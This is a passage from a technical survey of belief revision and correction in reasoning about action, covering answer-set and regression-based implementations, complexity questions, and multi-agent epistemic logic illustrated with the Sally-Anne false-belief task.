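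Hunter and Delgrande recommend the operator only where unnoticed actions can explain false beliefs. The extended litmus problem does not qualify because dipping never turns litmus paper into plain paper. An agent that believes it has litmus paper therefore cannot reach the pre-image, however many dips occur. The modeller would have to add an action such as swapping the paper, even if the paper was plain from the start.

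### Finding the paths with answer sets

The search for shortest paths is a task for *answer set programming*, in which a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a general-purpose solver finds the sets of conclusions, called *answer sets*, that fit them. The rules can use "not" to mean that nothing in the answer set establishes a claim. To describe paths of n steps, Hunter and Delgrande give every fluent and action a time and use four kinds of rule:

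| Rule | Example from the crocodile domain |
|---|---|
| effects | Sick(i + 1) if Feed(i), FullDuck(i) and ¬Chicken(i) |
| free choice of actions and of the starting state | Feed(i) if not ¬Feed(i); ¬Feed(i) if not Feed(i) |
| inertia | FullDuck(i + 1) if FullDuck(i) and not ¬FullDuck(i + 1) |
| one action at a time | ¬Exchange(i) if Feed(i) |

The two free-choice rules require every answer set to contain either Feed(i) or ¬Feed(i), but do not determine which. Each answer set then describes one path through the transition system.

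Hunter, Delgrande and Faber (2007), in *Using Answer Sets to Solve Belief Change Problems*, present a solver called BE that works this way and uses an existing answer set solver, smodels. Faber, in *Iterated Belief Change Implementation*, describes the details. BE builds a program for m hidden actions followed by the n actions that the agent knows about. It adds rules that make the initial beliefs true at the start, put the known actions in their places and make each observation true at its own time. It starts with m = 0 and raises m by one until an answer set exists. The states from time m onwards then give the belief trajectory. (The procedure in Hunter and Delgrande's paper starts with one hidden action, which can bring in an unnecessary event when the initial beliefs already fit the observation.)

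If observations conflict, BE first uses smodels to find and drop the ones that belief evolution with recency would discard.

BE accepts initial beliefs only as a list of literals joined by "and", so a user can't enter the belief that either the book or the magazine is on the floor, but not both. It also stops searching when the path exceeds 100 steps and prints a warning that it found no solution. This would happen in the extended litmus problem unless the user had added an action that changes the paper. Faber gives no running times.

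### Working backwards with formulas

Tardivo and colleagues instead compute the pre-image as a formula, using a technique called *regression*. Researchers had already used regression in planning. For example, *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* (Tuan, Baral and Son, 2006) defines a regression function for agents whose plans can include sensing actions.

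The regression of an observation through an action is the condition that must have been true before the action for the observation to be true after it. If an agent dips paper and it stays white, the condition is

¬Litmus ∧ ¬Red ∧ ¬Blue.

Adding ten irrelevant fluents to the domain would multiply the number of states in the pre-image by 1,024 but leave this formula unchanged. For a sensing action, the condition also includes the value the sensor returned.

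For a longer history, the method starts from the last observation, regresses it through the last action, joins the result to the observation before that, and continues back to the start. It then revises the initial beliefs by the resulting formula. Tardivo and colleagues offer two revision operators. Dalal's uses Hamming distance. Satoh's compares sets of changed fluents and rejects an explanation only if another one changes a proper subset of the same fluents. If one explanation changes only Acid and another changes Blue and Litmus, Dalal's operator selects the first, while Satoh's keeps both. According to Tardivo and colleagues, only Dalal's satisfies all the AGM postulates. In the extended litmus problem, both operators give the answer Hunter and Delgrande wanted, which is that the paper is plain and the liquid is unknown.

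The method also covers *static causal laws*, which state that whenever certain facts hold, others hold too. In the litmus domain, a law such as "¬Blue if Red" would rule out paper that is both red and blue. An earlier short paper, *A Logic Programming Approach to Regression Based Repair* (Pham, Pontelli and colleagues, 2020), lists these laws alongside statements about effects, sensing and the conditions under which an action is possible.

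Two of the restrictions are familiar. Every action must have only one possible result, because otherwise the observation may remain doubtful even after the repair, as with the lamp that may light up or blow its fuse. The observations must also be correct. Tardivo and colleagues begin with a robot that has been told the kitchen light is off and finds it on. The robot flips the switch twice to check that its sensor works and that the light doesn't come on by itself, and only then decides it was misinformed. Their program skips these checks and always treats the initial belief as the mistake. If no starting state fits the history, it returns an empty result, whereas BE would drop an observation.

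### How long the repair takes

Tardivo and colleagues wrote their program in the logic programming language Prolog and tested it on two domains. In one, a robot starts in the last of n rooms and believes that the lights are on in all of them. It tours the rooms, looks at each light, and finds that the one in the final room of the tour is off. The program finished within 30 minutes for up to ten rooms, which takes 20 fluents and a history of 19 actions. In the other, a robot opens the valves of a pipeline one after another, but the burner at the end does not start, so the robot must have been wrong about the initial state. With eight sections, which takes 16 fluents and seven actions, the program needed more than an hour.

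The pipeline took longer even though it had fewer fluents and a much shorter history. Tardivo and colleagues chose it because it has many static causal laws, and they found that the program spent most of its time checking whether each candidate formula leads to the observation. With ten rooms, one check can involve up to 2¹⁹ states, or about 524,000.

These times are slow for such small problems. A program could take every possible starting state, apply the actions in order and discard the state at the first observation that it does not fit. For ten rooms, that means at most 2²⁰ states and 19 actions, or about 20 million steps, which should take a modern computer seconds. For the pipeline, it means fewer than half a million steps. The tests therefore show that the Prolog program is inefficient, not that the repairs are hard to compute. Regression should help in domains with far more fluents,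 where there are too many states to enumerate, but Tardivo and colleagues did not test it there. They also did not compare it with BE, and wrote that Hunter and Delgrande's framework had no implementation.

Son has since turned to the same kind of belief correction for several agents. Thielscher and Son (2026) note in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* that multi-agent planning has no established theory of how to correct a false belief.

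### Is it hard to find the best history?

In their 2015 paper on graded world views, Hunter and Delgrande call a history a *pointwise minimum* if every state and action in it has the lowest rank available at its step. Before Trent reports that Bob's cookie has a bite out of it, the history in which nothing happens is a pointwise minimum. After the report there is none, because the lowest-ranked states and actions are a whole cookie, two steps without a bite and a bitten cookie, which cannot all occur in one history. When pointwise minima exist, they are exactly the most plausible histories.

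Hunter and Delgrande state that deciding whether a pointwise minimum exists is NP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. Checking a given history is easy. To show that finding one is hard, they use the problem of finding a *Hamiltonian path*, a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once. They use one observation for each of the 2ᵏ states that k fluents produce, and each observation ranks a different state lowest. With 20 fluents, the input would contain more than a million observations.

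However, the proof does not work. If each observation has its own single best state, the observations already fix the order in which the history must visit the states. The only remaining task is to check that an arrow leads from each state to the next, whereas the Hamiltonian path problem is hard because the order has to be found.

If the transition system and the ranks are written out in full, there is a fast method for every case. The method starts with the best initial states, follows the arrows of the best actions, keeps only the best states at the next step, and repeats. A pointwise minimum exists if any state is left at the end. The running time is proportional to the number of steps times the number of arrows. A similar method finds the history with the lowest sum of ranks, even when there is no pointwise minimum, by recording for each state the lowest sum of any history that ends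 there.

Computing the beliefs becomes hard again when the input is short. If a modeller describes the actions in a language such as A and writes the observations as formulas, the number of states is exponential in the number of fluents, and the fast method has to go through them all. Even deciding whether any state fits two observations of an unchanging world is then the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

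## Several agents and false beliefs about each other

When there is only one agent, an event it doesn't notice affects its beliefs only once it finds some trace of the event. If a second agent saw the event, that agent can immediately have beliefs about what the first one still believes.

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne story to test whether children understand that someone else can have a false belief. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it.

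### The story as a sequence of models

A belief state can represent what Sally thinks about the marble, but not what Anne thinks about Sally's beliefs. *Dynamic epistemic logic* uses a *Kripke model* instead. The model consists of *worlds*, each with a state, and a set of arrows for each agent. These arrows represent beliefs, not actions. If Sally has an arrow from world w to world v, then in w she considers v possible. In w, she believes a claim if it is true in every world her arrows from w lead to. The claim may be about somebody's beliefs, so the model also determines what Anne believes about Sally's beliefs.

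An *event model*, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced in 1998, has events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition and may change some fluents. If Sally has an arrow from event e to event f, then when e happens, she thinks that f may be happening. The *product update* combines the two models:

1. There is a new world (w, e) for every world w and every event e whose precondition is true in w.
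2. The state of (w, e) is the state of w with the changes that e makes.
3. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if it has one from w to v and one from e to f.

*Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) divides the story into four events. The fluents are Here (Sally is in the room) and Basket (the marble is in the basket).

| Event | State of the actual world | Other worlds |
|---|---|---|
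| at first | {Here} | none |
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | {Here, Basket} | none |
| Sally leaves | {Basket} | none |
| Anne moves the marble, unseen by Sally | w₁: ∅ | w₂: {Basket} |
| Sally comes back | w₁: {Here} | w₂: {Here, Basket} |

Both agents notice every event except Anne's move, which only Anne notices. The event model for the move has two events, *move* and *nothing*. Anne's arrows lead from each event to itself, while both of Sally's lead to *nothing*. In the resulting Kripke model, Anne's arrows lead from each world to itself, and both of Sally's lead to w₂, where the marble is in the basket. In the actual world w₁, Sally therefore believes that the marble is in the basket, and Anne knows that it is in the box. Anne also correctly believes that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Sally wrongly believes that Anne thinks it is in the basket too.

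In a harder version, Sally secretly watches from outside, and Anne doesn't know. *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA* (Son, 2024) uses this version to show a fault in mA, an action language for several agents. The modeller writes statements such as "Sally observes the move if she is watching", and the language generates the event model. Originally it checked the condition only in the actual world. Sally is watching there, so it gave her an arrow from *move* to *move* in every world, including the one Anne believes she is in, where Sally has gone. Anne then believes that Sally knows where the marble is.

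Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* formalises false-belief tasks of this kind and offers one fix. It gives each arrow in the event model a condition, which is checked separately in each world. Sally's arrow from *move* leads to *move* if she is watching and to *nothing* if she isn't.

| World | State | Sally's arrow leads to | Anne's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual): watching, marble moved | {Watching} | 1 | 2 |
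| 2: not watching, marble moved | ∅ | 4 | 2 |
| 3: watching, nothing happened | {Basket, Watching} | 3 | 4 |
| 4: not watching, nothing happened | {Basket} | 4 | 4 |

In world 1, Sally believes that the marble is in the box. Anne's arrow leads from world 1 to world 2, and Sally's leads from world 2 to world 4, where the marble is in the basket. So in world 1, Anne wrongly believes that Sally thinks it is in the basket.

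### Sally looks in the box

In the simpler version, Sally saw nothing. She now looks in the box while Anne stands by. The event model has an event *marble*, whose precondition is that the marble is not in the basket, and an event *empty*, whose precondition is that it is in the basket. Sally can tell them apart, so her arrows lead from each event to itself.

The new worlds are (w₁, *marble*), the actual world, and (w₂, *empty*). Sally's arrow from w₁ leads only to w₂, and her arrow from *marble* leads only to *marble*. Her new arrow would have to lead to (w₂, *marble*), which does not exist because the marble is in the basket in w₂. Sally therefore has no arrow from the actual world, so she believes every claim, including that the marble is in the basket and that it is not. Anne still considers only the actual world possible, so she now believes that Sally believes everything. Son describes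 an agent in this position as ignorant, but an ignorant agent has arrows to many worlds.

Logicians usually require beliefs to satisfy four axioms, known together as *KD45*.

| Axiom | In words | Condition on the agent's arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K | The agent believes what follows from its beliefs. | none |
| D | The agent never believes a contradiction. | At least one arrow leaves every world. |
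| 4 | If it believes something, it believes that it believes it. | If arrows lead from w to u and from u to v, one leads from w to v. |
| 5 | If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not. | If arrows lead from w to u and from w to v, one leads from u to v. |

The Kripke model before Sally looks and the event model both satisfy all four conditions, but their product violates D. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, notes that product update can turn a KD45 model into one that is not KD45, but that this cannot happen with *S5* models, in which agents are never wrong. In S5, every agent considers both the actual world and the actual event possible, so they also consider the combination possible. As with single agents, this problem arises only when somebody has a false belief.

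The same study describes a *cautious update*, in which an agent rejects information that contradicts its beliefs. This is reasonable when the information is an unbelievable lie, but with this update Sally would still believe that the marble is in the basket while looking at it in the box.

### Ranking worlds and events

In 2008, Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets replaced the arrows with plausibility orderings, one for each agent, on both worlds and events. An agent knows what is true in all the worlds it can compare with the actual one, and believes what is true in the most plausible of these. When an event occurs, the ordering on events takes priority, a rule called *action-priority update*. The new world (w, e) is at least as plausible as (v, f) if either

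- e is more plausible than f, and the agent can compare w and v, or
- e and f are equally plausible, and w is at least as plausible as v.

Suppose Sally finds *nothing* more plausible than *move* but does not rule out *move*. While she is away, she believes the marble is in the basket and considers the world in which Anne moved it less plausible. When she sees the marble in the box, only the world in which Anne moved it is left, so she believes the marble is in the box.

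The original rule leaves the facts of each world unchanged, so it needs an extension to cover Anne's move. Fang and Liu built the rule into the situation calculus, where actions can change facts. In their version, the agents' orderings may differ from one situation to another, whereas Shapiro and colleagues keep the ranks fixed.

In one example, a company is doing well, but Bob believes it is doing badly. Ann, who doesn't know either way, receives a letter about it, and Bob sees her read it. The modeller represents this as two possible actions: reading good news, which can happen only if the company is doing well, and reading bad news, which can happen only if it is not. Ann can tell the two apart, so she now knows that the company is doing well. Bob finds them equally plausible, so he still ranks the situations by his old ordering and believes the company is doing badly. He also now falsely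 believes that Ann has read bad news. If he then reads the letter himself, he corrects both mistakes.

Fang and Liu prove that belief in their theory always satisfies KD45. An agent can always compare the actual situation with itself, so the set of situations from which it picks the most plausible is never empty. For a single agent, the theory satisfies most of the AGM, update and Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

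However, the priority of events sometimes leads to odd conclusions. Suppose Sally thinks it barely possible that she absent-mindedly put the marble in the box herself. After her walk, she ranks the possibilities as follows.

| Order | Where she put it | While she was away | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basket | nothing | basket |
| 2 | box | nothing | box |
| 3 | basket | somebody moved it | box |
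| 4 | box | somebody moved it | basket |

When Sally finds the marble in the box, she concludes that she put it there, however sure she was that she hadn't. Under Shapiro and Pagnucco's rule for exogenous actions, she would always infer a hidden event instead, because the rule compares starting points first. The modeller can't avoid the problem by calling the two events equally plausible, because Sally would then have no opinion about where the marble was even before she looked. To make Sally's conclusion depend on how good her memory is, the modeller needs numbers, as in a graded world view.

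### Adding the missing arrow

Son, Loc Pham and Enrico Pontelli proposed a different repair in 2024, which keeps the Kripke model and changes the product. Earlier, Son, Pontelli and colleagues, in *Exploring the KD45n property of a Kripke model*, had preserved KD45 by restricting which models and events a modeller may use. The new product makes two changes, which Son explains:

1. If an agent would have no arrow from a new world (w, e), and it considers e possible when e happens, it gets an arrow from (w, e) to itself.
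2. If two new worlds get such arrows, and the agent's old arrows connected them indirectly, for example because both led to the same third world, the agent also gets arrows between them.

The first change repairs Sally's beliefs. She gets an arrow from (w₁, *marble*) to itself, so she believes that the marble is in the box. The second change prevents agents from learning too much. In Son's example, an agent C is wrong about one fact and has no opinion about whether a coin lies heads up. If only the first change is made, C also learns how the coin lies when somebody announces the truth about the first fact.

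The new product preserves KD45 if the event model satisfies KD45 and one further condition. The condition is that, for each event and agent, either the agent considers the event possible when it happens, or at least one of the events the agent considers possible can happen in every world. All the event models that Son's action language generates meet this condition.

Son also reports that, under the repair, an agent that corrects a false belief by looking ends up with no false beliefs about any fluent. This property was discovered after publication and is hard to justify. Suppose Anne also turned off a lamp in another room while Sally was out. When Sally looks in the box, her new arrow leads to the actual world, where the lamp is off, so she learns about the lamp by finding the marble. The repair can also remove true beliefs. If C had correctly believed that the coin lay heads up, the second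 change could link the actual world to one where it lies tails up, and C would lose the belief. Son concludes that the second change needs to be used more carefully.

Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, use separate operators for knowledge and belief, and count as knowledge only what an agent currently observes. According to Son, their approach preserves KD45 but focuses on beliefs about beliefs, nested at most two deep.

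### Postulates for several agents

Thielscher and Son (2026) ask what a rational revision should look like when one Kripke model represents everybody's beliefs. The new information is always that some agent a comes to believe a claim φ about the world, written B_a φ. K is the set of everything true in the actual world of the model, including what each agent believes. They compare two such sets only by their *first-degree beliefs*, which are beliefs about the world and not about anybody's beliefs.

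Expansion gives agent a its own copy of the model and removes a's arrows to worlds where φ is false. The other agents keep the original, so they don't notice that a has learned anything. Seven of the eight AGM postulates then carry over with B_a φ in place of φ. For example, Vacuity, which corresponds to AGM4, requires revision to keep every first-degree belief that expansion would give, unless a believed that φ was false. Consistency is split into two postulates, and the postulates for repeated revision may involve two agents. In the table, ≐ means that the first-degree beliefs are the same, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

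| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency 1 | If φ is consistent, B_a ⊥ ∉ K * B_a φ | The agent that learns φ ends up with consistent beliefs. |
| Consistency 2 | If φ is consistent and B_b ⊥ ∉ K, then B_b ⊥ ∉ K * B_a φ | Nobody else's beliefs become inconsistent. |
| DP1 | If B_b ψ entails B_a φ, then (K * B_a φ) * B_b ψ ≐ K * B_b ψ | A stronger later belief makes the earlier one redundant. |
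| DP2 | If B_b ψ entails B_a ¬φ, then (K * B_a φ) * B_b ψ ≐ K * B_b ψ | A contradictory later belief cancels the earlier one. |
| DP3 | If B_a φ ∈ K * B_b ψ, then B_a φ ∈ (K * B_a φ) * B_b ψ | If a would believe φ after b learns ψ, a also does so after learning φ first. |
| DP4 | If B_a ¬φ ∉ K * B_b ψ, then B_a ¬φ ∉ (K * B_a φ) * B_b ψ | If a would not reject φ after b learns ψ, learning φ first does not change that. |
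| Independence | If B_a ¬φ ∉ K * B_b ψ, then B_a φ ∈ (K * B_a φ) * B_b ψ | In that case, a also keeps its belief in φ. |

Apart from trivial cases, one belief entails another only if both belong to the same agent, so DP1 and DP2 concern one agent who learns two things.

Thielscher and Son test three operators:

- *Full meet* expands the model if the agent did not reject φ. Otherwise it starts again from a model in which nobody has any opinions, and adds φ.
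- *ev* uses an event model. If the agent considers φ possible, it drops the worlds where φ is false. If the agent believes that φ is false, it keeps all the worlds the agent considers possible and changes each of them to make φ true.
- *rb* changes each of these worlds in this way even if the agent considered φ possible.

Full meet provably satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates, as well as DP1, DP3 and DP4. This shows how weak the AGM postulates are, since under full meet everybody loses all their other beliefs when Sally finds the marble in the box, and Anne no longer knows where she put it. Full meet violates Independence for the same reason. If Anne learns that it is raining and Sally then corrects a mistaken belief, Anne forgets that it is raining.

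Thielscher and Son state that ev satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates and, with some restrictions, the others, and that rb satisfies all of them. Neither claim about the AGM postulates holds in general. Suppose Sally believes that two lamps are either both on or both off. The table shows what each operator makes her believe.

| Operator | She learns that lamp 1 is on | She then learns that it is off | She learns only that it is off |
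|---|---|---|---|
| full meet | both are on | lamp 1 is off, no opinion on lamp 2 | both are off |
| ev | both are on | lamp 1 is off, lamp 2 is on | both are off |
| rb | lamp 1 is on, no opinion on lamp 2 | lamp 1 is off, no opinion on lamp 2 | lamp 1 is off, no opinion on lamp 2 |

DP2 requires the last two columns to agree, which they do only for rb. But rb violates Vacuity, which requires Sally to conclude from lamp 1 being on that lamp 2 is on too. Instead, rb changes the world with both lamps off into one with only lamp 1 on, as if somebody had switched it on. So rb is an update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, not a revision. The proof sketch for rb relies on properties of changing a single world, where update and revision coincide.

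The operator ev has the same problem when the new information contradicts the agent's beliefs. Suppose Sally also believes that the marble is in the basket. If she learns that it is in the box and then that lamp 1 is on, she concludes that lamp 2 is on. If she learns both at once, ev changes each world separately, so she has no opinion about lamp 2. This violates Subexpansion, the counterpart of AGM8.

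Both operators also fail to preserve KD45, and the postulates do not rule this out. When Sally sees the marble in the box, ev and rb change which world she considers possible, but her arrow from the new world still leads to the old one, where the marble is in the basket. She therefore believes that the marble is in the box, but also believes that she thinks it is in the basket. Both operators preserve axiom D but lose 4 and 5, the reverse of the standard product.

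Thielscher and Son describe DP2 as hard to satisfy because an operator has to deal with false beliefs and loses information when it removes an agent's arrows, but they don't prove that any set of their postulates is impossible to satisfy. For one agent, an impossibility result follows from the earlier example of the bird's colour. In a single-agent KD45 model, the worlds the agent considers possible all lead to one another, so the model contains only the actual state and a belief state. As with C2, no operator that returns such models and depends only on what is true in them can satisfy both DP2 and Vacuity.

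The argument does not directly extend to several agents, because the model may still record the first agent's old belief within another agent's beliefs about the first agent. A plausibility ordering is a more natural place to keep that information. Thielscher and Son note that Baltag and Smets's agents have such orderings and their own agents do not, and they leave a detailed comparison to later work.

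### Does Sally work out who moved the marble?

Anne knows where the marble is because she moved it. So if Sally works out what happened, she should also come to believe that Anne knows.

| Account | Where Sally thinks the marble is | Where she thinks Anne thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| standard product | everywhere | everywhere |
| Son's new product | box | box |
| rb | box | basket |
| Fang and Liu | box | box |

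Under rb, Sally changes only her belief about the marble, so she thinks that Anne is mistaken. (With ev as printed, Anne has no arrows in the world that Sally considers possible, so Sally thinks that Anne believes everything.) Son's product gives the right answer, but only because it moves Sally to the actual world, which makes all her beliefs about fluents true. She has no belief that somebody moved the marble, because the product's language cannot express past events.

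In Fang and Liu's theory, Sally does find an explanation for the marble being in the box. Each situation contains its whole history, and the only situation she still considers possible is one in which Anne moved the marble. Single-agent accounts that allow exogenous actions can also give this result, but belief evolution can't. It assumes Sally's record is correct, and in that record she put the marble in the basket and nobody took it out. Seeing it in the box therefore counts as an impossible observation, and she ignores it.

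The explanation is available only because the modeller included Anne's move among the events that Sally considered implausible but possible. Son's product does not require this, and can correct Sally's belief even if it never occurred to her that somebody might touch the marble.
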